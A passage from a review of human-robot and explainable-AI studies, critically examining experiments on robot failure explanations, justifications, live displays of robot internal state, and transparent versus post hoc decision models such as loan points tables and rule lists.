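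The experiment on cars grouped goals with desires and intentions and did not rate beliefs separately, so it cannot show whether a robot should mention its goals or its beliefs. Knowing the robot's goal helps the owner predict what it will do when circumstances change. If the robot states a belief, such as how wide a gap is, she can check and correct it.

### When something goes wrong

LeMasurier and colleagues tested whether people could identify why a robot had failed. In their videos, a robot had to move a screw from a bin to a tray called a caddy while an experimenter interfered. Each of the 186 participants saw three failures with three kinds of explanation. In one, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In another, it named the failed step afterwards. In the third, it used its monitors to warn people before attempting the step and named the condition that would make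 it fail. The table shows how many people then picked the true cause from a list.

| True cause | No explanation | Failed step, afterwards | Cause, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Telling people which step had failed helped little, and for the empty bin it misled them. Of those who heard this explanation, 52 per cent concluded that the bin held screws the robot couldn't detect, compared with 5 per cent of those who heard no explanation. "I was not able to detect screw" was true, but it suggested a fault in the robot's vision, and a worker who believed that might check the camera and leave the bin empty. Across the three failures, people who were told the failed step were also more confident in their answers than people who heard no explanation, averaging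 5.7 against 5.2 out of 7.

In this experiment, people preferred the explanation that was most useful to them. The warning was the favourite of 127 people, while 49 chose the failed step and 7 the bare message. Average trust was 4.5 out of 7 with the warning, 4.1 with the failed step and 3.7 with neither. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend warnings partly for their timing, but the warnings also contained the cause, which the later explanations left out. The cause probably accounts for most of the improvement in diagnosis, since people can't tell that a bin is empty just from knowing a few seconds earlier that a step will fail. Testing a robot that gave the same cause after the failure would show how much the timing matters. One participant saw a benefit in some delay, because it would give the robot time to try to fix the problem itself.

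A household robot that can't carry out a request may solve the problem on its own and then have to explain what it did instead. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) describes a user who asks a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household has told it to keep the counter clear because of wet paint, so the robot puts the groceries on the table. The researchers presented similar stories to 162 people online. Trust and satisfaction were higher when the robot found an alternative and explained it. However, the only version without an explanation was also the only one in which the robot did nothing about the problem, so people may have been responding to the alternative rather than the explanation.

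Lee and colleagues' participants were less willing to leave the solution to the robot when safety or privacy was at stake or the task was complicated. In a second study, 24 people interacted with a real robot, and the combination of action and explanation they preferred depended on the type and severity of the risk. A robot that chooses another place for groceries can reasonably explain itself afterwards, but people would probably want to be told before it chose another place for their medicine.

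A robot may also refuse a request on purpose. Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help immediately. Trust fell about equally whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained. Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed this benefit.

In another experiment, an explanation mattered most at the start. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised an unfamiliar robot while doing a task of their own. Those who had been told how the robot would behave spent more of the first trials on their own task. After several trials the two groups trusted the robot equally, presumably because everyone had seen how it behaved. These changes did not show up in the participants' questionnaire answers. Paying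 more attention to one's own task is an improvement only if the robot can safely go unsupervised.

Rosenthal and Carter's result is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask for ratings after a single meeting. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), for example, reports that explanations affected people's trust in a robot and their acceptance of it, but not their anxiety. Such effects may shrink once people have some experience of the robot.

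### Justifying a broken rule

Sometimes people understand why a robot did something but still object to it. They then want a justification, which gives the norms or values that the action served. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that produces justifications from the rules of the shopping robot described earlier, which can afford the glasses or the watch but not both.

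When the user asks why something happened, the program first checks whether it did. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. Next, the program checks whether the robot could have acted differently. If so, it constructs an alternative plan and compares the rules that each plan would break. If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. The user can then ask how it would have done this and why that would have been worse.

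The system can also report that there was no good reason for a choice. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule. A text generator trained on human explanations might well have invented a preference for glasses. But the robot's answers can be unhelpful. When asked "Why didn't you buy everything?", it replies that this was impossible, without mentioning money. The program also assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the robot has found the best plan. These assumptions will often be false outside a simulated shop.

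Kasenberg and colleagues report that people found the system's answers more intelligible than simpler versions. The answers also gave people a better mental model of the robot and more trust that it followed its norms in a principled way. These results are promising because the answers people liked came from the same rules as the robot's behaviour.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three much larger experiments, with 3,596 people, in which a robot faced two conflicting norms and had to break one. Justifying the robot's choice reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than only explaining why it had acted. This was true even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice, although they still blamed it.

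A company might therefore be tempted to have a language model pick whichever value sounds best, even if that value played no part in the robot's decision. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, suggests that a robot could also show simulated regret after doing something the user dislikes. This may calm people, but unlike a norm the robot follows, it doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do next time.

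People can also be suspicious of kindness. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, describe earlier experiments in which someone offered people a cookie and two dollars. When a person or a robot makes a generous offer like this without explaining it sufficiently, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. The explanation in those experiments was that whoever made the offer had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues thought implausible for a robot. To reassure people, an explanation evidently has to fit what they believe about robots, but an explanation that fits may still be false.

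### Do people help a robot better after an explanation?

An explanation is most useful when the robot may be wrong, because people who know what its verdict is based on have some chance of noticing what it missed. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot that scouted locations for threats. One version was always right, while another had a faulty camera and missed threats that only a camera could detect. The robot either gave its verdict alone or added how confident it was or what its sensors had registered. With the faulty robot, better explanations were associated with better decisions by participants.

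In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve participants taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding the arm by hand. The robot had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. It had not learned from earlier demonstrations how much one of these aims mattered. Before the participants gave new demonstrations, the robot either said nothing, carried the mug along the path it currently rated best, or said what it was uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

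Only the last approach improved what the robot learned. The robot's score rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale, but fell by 0.018 when it had said nothing and by 0.016 when it had shown its path. The improvement also depended on the learning program giving the named aim extra weight in the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly.

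The explanation changed how people taught. With it, they nearly always said they had concentrated on the aim the robot named, but after watching the robot's path they often misidentified the problem. Yet just five of the twelve participants liked the explanation best, while five preferred to see the path and two wanted neither. One person who chose the path said it was easier to make a small correction to an existing movement than to start afresh. Perceived effort was about the same in all three conditions. With so few participants the split is uncertain, but a designer who relied on these preferences would have had no reason to choose the explanation, which worked best.

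Liking and usefulness are even harder to separate when the listener can't see what the robot is doing. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot guide dog in a hallway. Two of their 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. A language model received a list of obstacles from the robot's camera and had to comment in eight words or fewer. In two of the three versions, it also received the planned path.

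People were most satisfied when the robot mentioned obstacles and the path and spoke about every three seconds. This version averaged 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for obstacles alone and 3.26 for a version that included the path but spoke every two seconds. Only the difference between the two versions with the path was statistically reliable. People liked to hear about an obstacle and then what the robot would do about it, and they reported more trust when it did what it had announced.

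The average hides a difference between the ten sighted participants and the two who were blind or visually impaired, the group the robot is meant for. Sighted participants found the most frequent comments excessive, but the other two did not report being overloaded. Those two also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, while some sighted participants wanted metres. Two people are too few to base a design on, but their answers are a reason not to rely on those of the other ten.

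Both also liked the robot's definite tone, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But the versions that used the planned path sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and a blind user, who cannot check the hallway by looking, may discover the mistake only after starting to turn. The camera system also did not detect walls or support beams, and some participants bumped into them. Satisfaction with the explanations correlated at 0.949 with trust in the robot, but Young and colleagues did not test whether people anticipated its movements any better.

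## Do people understand a robot better when they can see its inner state?

A robot can show its inner state on a screen while it works, instead of summarizing it aloud in a few words. In experiments, people who saw such a display described the robot more accurately, or predicted its behavior better, than people who only watched it move. However, there is no good evidence that a live display teaches people more than a clear explanation afterwards. The displays that helped also didn't show raw data, because designers had already turned the robot's state into a few named goals or actions.

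### A robot with six drives

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson at the University of Bath tested a live display on people who knew nothing about the robot. The robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. Its plan had six drives, or possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that activated it. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority.

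| Drive | When it becomes active | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The robot is near an obstacle and has not slept for some time | Shuts down for a fixed period to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
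| Detect Human | The robot has left the last person it found, and registers heat and an obstacle ahead | Moves about and shows coloured lights, so that a person will move and confirm the detection |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors register something close | Reverses a little and turns to the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is not sleeping | Drives around and steers clear of obstacles |

A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one, so a roaming robot that comes too close to a wall switches to Emergency Avoid. The priority of Sleep starts very low and rises until the robot has slept. Spectators can't see the drives or their priorities, so to someone who doesn't know the plan, a sleeping R5 looks broken and the coloured lights look like decoration.

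The display came from a program for finding faults in such plans. It drew the plan as a tree and lit up the parts that were running. The researchers hid most of the lower branches, leaving mainly the six drives, and did not tell viewers what the labels meant.

In the first study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with various objects and a researcher, and 23 of them saw a version that included the display. Afterwards, all the participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group it came from. In the second study, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes, and 27 of them were also shown the display on a large monitor beside the pen.

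| | Video only | Video with display | Live robot only | Live robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was large both times and very unlikely to be due to chance. (The live study seems to have included a fourth question, which would make its maximum score 8, although the paper gives 6.) People who saw only the video averaged less than a third of the available points, yet two-thirds of them said they understood the robot's objective. Adding the display to the video nearly doubled the average score but hardly changed how many people said they understood.

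The test somewhat favoured the display. Anyone who read "Detect Human" on the screen had most of the answer to what the robot was doing, and visitors at the science centre could keep watching while they filled in the questionnaire. Nobody had to predict what R5 would do next. The display gave people useful information, but the scores partly measure whether they had read the labels.

Even then, many people missed a lot. Wortham and colleagues had also asked the video group why the robot stopped every so often. The Sleep drive lit up each time the robot shut down, but only one person who saw the display gave that as the reason. The researchers left the question out of the score because it was ambiguous: the robot also paused to scan. They reworded it for the live study, and six people answered correctly. Other viewers invented purposes for the robot. One participant with a technical degree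 suspected that it was making a three-dimensional map and might then throw something into a bucket.

In the video study, people who saw the robot's drives were more likely to say that it was "thinking", though they did not rate it as more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected them to use fewer human terms for the robot. The researchers suggest that people regard moving around a room as easy and were surprised by how much decision-making it took. The difference in how many said the robot was "thinking" only just reached statistical significance, and the smaller difference in the live study could easily be chance.

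A later experiment did not reproduce this result. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) tested an augmented reality phone app. Visitors with the app pointed a phone at R5 and saw its drives displayed beside it in the live camera picture. Of these visitors, 10 out of 20 said that the robot was thinking, compared with 11 out of 21 without the app. But people with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). Seventeen out of 20 would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 out of 20 without the app. There is some doubt about these figures because the paper's description of its method labels the two groups the other way round from its tables.

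Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app may have reassured people by showing them that R5 had no recording equipment. Yet one app user they quote believed that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures", as did someone without the app. The researchers did not score the descriptions for accuracy, so their experiment shows that a display can make a robot more appealing, but not whether this display helped people understand R5 better.

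### Speaking the drives aloud

A live display can also be spoken. In *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017), the robot R5 said aloud which behaviour it was selecting, in real time. People understood R5 significantly better when it spoke than when it was silent, and the gain was comparable to the one from the screen. The speech had no significant effect on their emotional response.

*Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports further online experiments with larger and more international samples. Both the screen and the speech again improved people's mental models, but accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any experiment. The talking robot also made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour. Wortham worried that this could make a talking robot better at deceiving people than a silent one.

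He also put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People found the covered robot more intelligent and likeable, although it behaved almost identically, and they described it more accurately, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew their attention away from the display, which then helped less. A designer who tests a display on an uncovered robot may overestimate how much it will help once the robot has an appealing cover.

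The Bath experiments with the screen and the voice both compared a live account with no account. Telling visitors afterwards, "It was looking for people, and it flashed its lights to make you move," might have raised scores as much as the display did, because that sentence answers two of the three questions in the video study.

### Opening a medicine bottle

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared live displays with an explanation given afterwards. The robot in the study had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a force-sensing glove. The task is hard to follow by eye because video doesn't show how hard a gripper is pressing on a cap.

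Two parts of the program chose each action. A symbolic planner treated actions as words and a successful attempt as a sentence, and it learned a grammar G of the sentences people had used. After a sequence of actions s, it gave the next action a the probability

p(a | s, G) = p(s followed by a | G) / p(s | G)

where each term on the right is the probability that a sentence in the grammar begins that way. In a simple grammar from the paper, every attempt starts with a grasp, and then 60 per cent continue with a push and 40 per cent with a pinch. After a grasp, the planner would therefore give the push a probability of 0.6. The other part, a neural network, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot combined the two and took the action that was most probable given both the grammar and the forces. It opened bottles significantly more often this way than with either part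 alone.

Each part had its own display. The symbolic panel showed the planner's tree of named actions and the steps it chose as the robot worked. The force panel showed the gripper's palm, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force.

The researchers divided 150 students into five equal groups, all of which watched the same videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw no explanation, three saw one or both panels beside the video, and one read a short text at the end. The text summarised why the robot had succeeded or failed, for example by naming as the key actions three pushes and three twists of the cap. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt in stages, without any explanation, and chose the robot's next action from eight options. Guessing would give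 12.5 per cent. The averages, which Edmonds and colleagues give in a supplement, were:

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Symbolic panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Force panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |

People who saw the symbolic panel, alone or with the force panel, reported significantly more trust than those who read the text or had no explanation. People who saw only the force panel did not. Those who read the text also did significantly better at prediction than those with no explanation, and they did not differ significantly from any of the panel groups. The group with both panels scored 5 percentage points higher than the text group, but the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 6-point advantage for the text to a 16-point advantage for the panels.

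The paper's main conclusion, that live visualisations are more effective than text summaries, is about trust. Other designers have relied on it, and *Immersive Explainability* (2025), for example, cites it as a reason to display a robot's navigation decisions live in virtual reality. But every group had watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so a higher trust rating was not necessarily more accurate. Edmonds and colleagues also used correct predictions as a measure of trust, because they assumed that people trust a machine more if they can predict it. The text group contradicts this assumption, since it predicted the robot better than people with no explanation did but trusted it no more.

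The trust results are also statistically fragile. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, and Edmonds and colleagues judged each one by the usual 5 per cent threshold. Under a strict correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences in trust would remain significant. In prediction, the symbolic panel and the two panels together would each still have a significant advantage over no explanation.

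### What made the symbolic panel work?

The symbolic panel and the text differed in at least three ways. The panel showed every action live in a diagram, while the text described only the key actions, in sentences, at the end. Edmonds and colleagues favour timing and detail as the reasons for the panel's success, and recommend tying explanations closely to what the robot is doing at that moment. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of timing, detail and format. It would have needed a group that saw the full sequence of named actions after the video, and another that heard a brief commentary during it.

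The force panel was live too, so being live was clearly not enough. The group that saw only this panel did not predict the robot significantly better than people with no explanation, and this was not merely because they couldn't read it. The researchers had already excluded 13 students who failed a check on whether they understood the panel. If all 13 came from the two groups that saw it, as seems likely, more than one in six students in those groups could not read it. In ordinary use nobody removes the confused users, so the force panel would probably do worse.

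The prediction test also favoured the symbolic panel and the text. Its options included "push on the cap", "twist the cap" and "pull the cap", the kinds of action that both described. People with the force panel had to translate colours into those words. The test was reasonable, since users need to know which action comes next, but a question about when the robot was pressing too hard might have favoured the force panel.

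The symbolic panel showed part of the robot's actual decision process, but in terms that people had supplied. They had divided the demonstrations into actions and labelled them, and engineers had designed each basic movement by hand. R5's drives were also part of a plan that somebody wrote. A robot controlled by a single large network has no such list of actions or drives to display, so its designers would first have to find quantities inside it that mean something to a lay user. The same problem arises with language models. *Immersive Explainability* avoids this problem by highlighting objects according to feature attributions, which are post hoc explanations even though they are displayed live.

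Even an accurate panel can leave out what mattered to the robot's success. On the bottle with the most difficult lock, the robot did better with the force model alone than with the planner alone, because it needed information about forces to pinch the cap correctly. Yet the symbolic panel alone earned almost as much trust as both panels together. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that it gave people the sense that the robot was making rational decisions, and they advise robot builders to include components that win trust alongside those that perform the task. A builder who followed that advice could display the most reassuring part of the program while hiding the part that most often determines whether the robot succeeds.

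### Newer displays

More recent experiments have separated some of these factors, though none of them repeats the medicine-bottle comparison. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, varied the format and detail of a live display and left the robot's program unchanged. Their 25 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm that also tried to guess which object they wanted. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

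u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has guessed, and α grows with the robot's confidence in that guess. If someone wants the bottle but the robot is fairly confident they want the cup, the arm will drift towards the cup, and the person can't tell why.

The simple visual display drew a box around the object the robot had guessed. The detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates and gave the robot's confidence in each. One spoken version named the new guess whenever it changed, and the other read out the likely candidates with percentages. With each of the four, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no feedback. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Knowing the robot's current guess therefore helped people coordinate with it,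 but seeing or hearing its full set of probabilities added no measurable benefit.

Preferences depended on the task. When people put groceries on shelves, 52 per cent liked the detailed visual display best. When they sorted recycling on a cluttered table, only 16 per cent did, and 48 per cent preferred the single box. One person who had enjoyed the confidence figures in the first task said of the second, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Only the single box reliably raised trust, and only in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Few people liked hearing the percentages, and one was too distracted by them to concentrate. The participants were steering the robot themselves, and someone merely waiting for it may have more attention to spare.

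There is less evidence on the timing of feedback. *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025) compared ways of showing people what a robot had learned while they taught it to sand a box. People rated continuous feedback higher than discrete feedback for understanding, but the differences were not significant. In interviews, people said that the headset's narrow field of view and the constantly changing graphics made it hard to take everything in.

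A live display has an obvious use when the robot is out of sight. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) had 30 people send a robot to fetch things such as water or fruit from another room. In one condition, people waited without updates. In the other, a second robot beside them announced and displayed the first one's progress in everyday terms such as searching, grasping and delivering. With the updates, people's ratings of how well they understood what was going on rose from 3.12 to 4.31 out of 5, and 83 per cent preferred having them. The researchers did not test what people had understood. In the condition with updates, the robot also asked for permission before trying again after a failure, and this added control may explain some of the better ratings.

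The share of waiting time that people spent facing something relevant to the task rose from 15.8 to 84.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it could equally be a drawback. Rosenthal and Carter saw it as a good sign when people with an explanation paid more attention to their own work. Someone who sends a robot for a glass of water may not want to follow its progress for three minutes, although they would want to know if it got stuck.

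People can also look at a robot's plan before it moves. In *SHRIMP* (2026), users described a household task, such as setting a table, and the system turned the description into a sequence of basic robot actions. Users rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit the sequence than when it was hidden. One participant valued seeing where the system had interpreted a request differently from how they meant it, and another used the sequence to improve their description of a step. The ratings don't separate the effect of seeing the plan from the effect of being able to edit it. But unlike the spectators at the Bath pen, these users could check their understanding by comparing the plan with what they had asked for, and they could correct the plan before the robot acted.

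## Do people understand a decision system better when they are shown the model itself?

A lender could show a loan applicant the rule it used to decide. In several experiments, people who saw a simple model answered more questions about it correctly than people who had only a post hoc explanation. But the gains were often small, and seeing the model sometimes made people less likely to notice its mistakes.

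### The case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her main argument is against explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. The imitation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

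An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the records she studied, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a second model could imitate such a program fairly well by using race, even if the program itself never did. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was mistaken when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

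People who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person, so if clerks get 1 per cent of them wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

Her alternative for the same task is a short list of rules, which a program called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida:

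1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

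share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones, especially when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and starting again.

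### Objections to Rudin's argument

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) tested models on credit records. A plain weighted sum ranked a good risk above a bad one 79.1 per cent of the time and a neural network 79.4 per cent, and several more elaborate models that count as interpretable beat both. But on a dataset about types of forest cover, which also consists of meaningful quantities, the weighted sum was right 73 per cent of the time and the network 97 per cent. Rudin's claim therefore looks sound for lenders but does not hold for every table of data.

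Lipton pointed out that a readable rule may still be too long to follow. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that people can inspect a model without learning why it looks the way it does. The refused applicant could read that each year in a job earns three points and still not know why it isn't two.

Rudin's argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong also doesn't apply to every kind of explanation. It applies to LIME, which approximates the original model with a simpler one. But a counterfactual such as "a loan of £2,000 would have passed" comes from the original model, so it is true. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another. For example, one applicant may easily cut a debt by $1,000 while another can't.

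Companies object to readable models partly because they can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for a list of four rules. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this. One of her proposals would forbid opaque models for certain important decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Another objection is that people will game a rule they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed rule rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score has become a better risk. The points table in the next experiment doesn't meet this demanding standard.

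Claims that a model is transparent may also go unchecked. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 practitioners, nine of whom used only interpretable models. It describes such models as faithful by construction, so these nine did not have to check whether an explanation reflects the model. But customers may still be unable to use a faithful model to work anything out.

### A refused loan in France

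John-Mathews (2021) examined this question in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500, and divided them into four groups of 100. Everyone learned which six facts about them the system had used, and the first group learned nothing else. The second group saw the complete decision rule as a points table. The third saw a chart of Shapley values, with green bars for facts that had helped and red bars for facts that had hurt. The fourth read two counterfactuals: the bank would have accepted a request for between €3,000 and €4,000, or a repayment period of less than 12 months.

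The points table came from a weighted sum with whole-number weights, and the other two explanations from a small neural network. John-Mathews trained both on the same 1,000 German credit records. They were about equally accurate, and he chose an applicant for whom both models gave the same post hoc explanation. This is how the table scored that applicant:

| Fact | Applicant | Points | Range of possible points |
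|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €1,500 | 43 | 37 to 52 |
| Repayment period | 26 months | 9 | 0 to 37 |
| Instalments as a share of income | 4% | 36 | 36 to 39 |
| Years in employment | 5 | 42 | 31 to 42 |
| Property | Car | 38 | 37 to 48 |
| Earlier loans approved by the bank | 1 | 33 | 33 or 37 |

The total is 201, and the bank accepted only applicants with more than 210.

Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they understood the system, knew how to change their request to get the loan, and could predict the result for another request. They then answered two test questions on each of these abilities. For understanding, they decided whether the instalments and the years in employment had counted for or against them. For actionability, they chose a new amount and a new repayment period to try to improve their chances. For generalisation, they predicted the effect of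 having life insurance as their property and of having more loans approved in the past.

| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Tested understanding (0 to 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Perceived actionability (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Tested actionability (0 to 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
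| Perceived generalisation (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Tested generalisation (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points table did best on two of the three tests. Shapley values did best on understanding, probably because readers could see both answers in the colours of the bars. With the points table, they had to notice that 36 points for instalments was the lowest possible score, although it still added to the total. John-Mathews tested each explanation only against no explanation, so the gap between 1.52 and 1.36 could be due to chance.

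Shapley values also produced the clearest case of false confidence. They made people significantly more likely to say they knew how to get the loan, but hardly improved their answers about how to get it. The chart showed that the repayment period had hurt the application, but not which period would have been better.

The counterfactual group was shown both answers to the actionability test and still averaged only 1.05 out of 2. Some may not have believed one of the answers, which was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500. Common sense suggests asking for less, which would also explain why people without an explanation scored so low. Under the points table, this answer was actually wrong. Asking for €3,500 would have added nine points, for a total of exactly 210, and the bank would have refused again. Cutting the repayment period to eight months would have added ten points, which was just enough.

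On generalisation, the counterfactual group did worse than people given no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the facts they mention and away from the rest, and that companies could use them to withhold information. But "I don't know" did not count as a right answer, so some of these participants may have lost marks for saying it when they realised that their explanation did not mention life insurance. The points table listed life insurance, at one point less than a car.

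John-Mathews describes the results as preliminary, and they come from a single imaginary application. Even so, the experiment shows that publishing the whole rule can help people answer questions the designer of an explanation did not expect.

### Seeing the model or trying it out

People can also learn how a system behaves by changing the inputs and watching the result, without seeing the rule. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with showing people the rule, in a study of 199 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The system sorted applicants to a master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept, using a weighted sum of 15 facts about each applicant.

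Some participants saw a bar that showed how the weighted facts added up and the boundaries between the classes. Others saw only the facts and the decision. Half of each group could change an applicant's details and see the new decision, and the rest could only browse fixed examples. A control group saw only a list of the facts the system considered. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three of the facts so people couldn't rely on their own ideas about admissions.

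| | Correct answers (of 12) | Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Hidden model, fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Visible model, fixed examples | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Hidden model, adjustable | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Visible model, adjustable | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

People who could change the inputs to a hidden model did better than people who could see the model but not change its inputs, though they also took longer. Cheng and colleagues report that seeing the model added 1.09 correct answers, but their analysis appears to count the control group among those with a hidden model. In their table, the averages for visible and hidden models differ by only 0.8 with fixed examples and 0.6 with adjustable ones, and either difference alone could be due to chance.

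Seeing the model did not make people feel they understood it significantly better. The researchers suggest that the bar revealed how complicated the system was, which may have made people less confident than their answers justified. None of the displays affected trust. Some participants objected to having a machine decide about admissions at all, and showing them more clearly how it calculated its decisions did not address that objection.

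### Missing the model's mistakes

The largest experiments on visible models tested whether people use them well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. Their simplest model was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Some people saw this formula with its numbers, and others saw only its predictions. Two more groups had a model that used eight facts, which was visible to one group and hidden from the other. All the groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

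In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw 12 apartments. One group had no model and only estimated the prices. The others guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the formula for a model that used two facts were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed these predictions no more closely than people with a hidden model that used eight facts. On average, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

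The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at $1,516,000, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but few buyers would pay $350,000 for each extra bathroom in a one-bedroom home. People who could see the model stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

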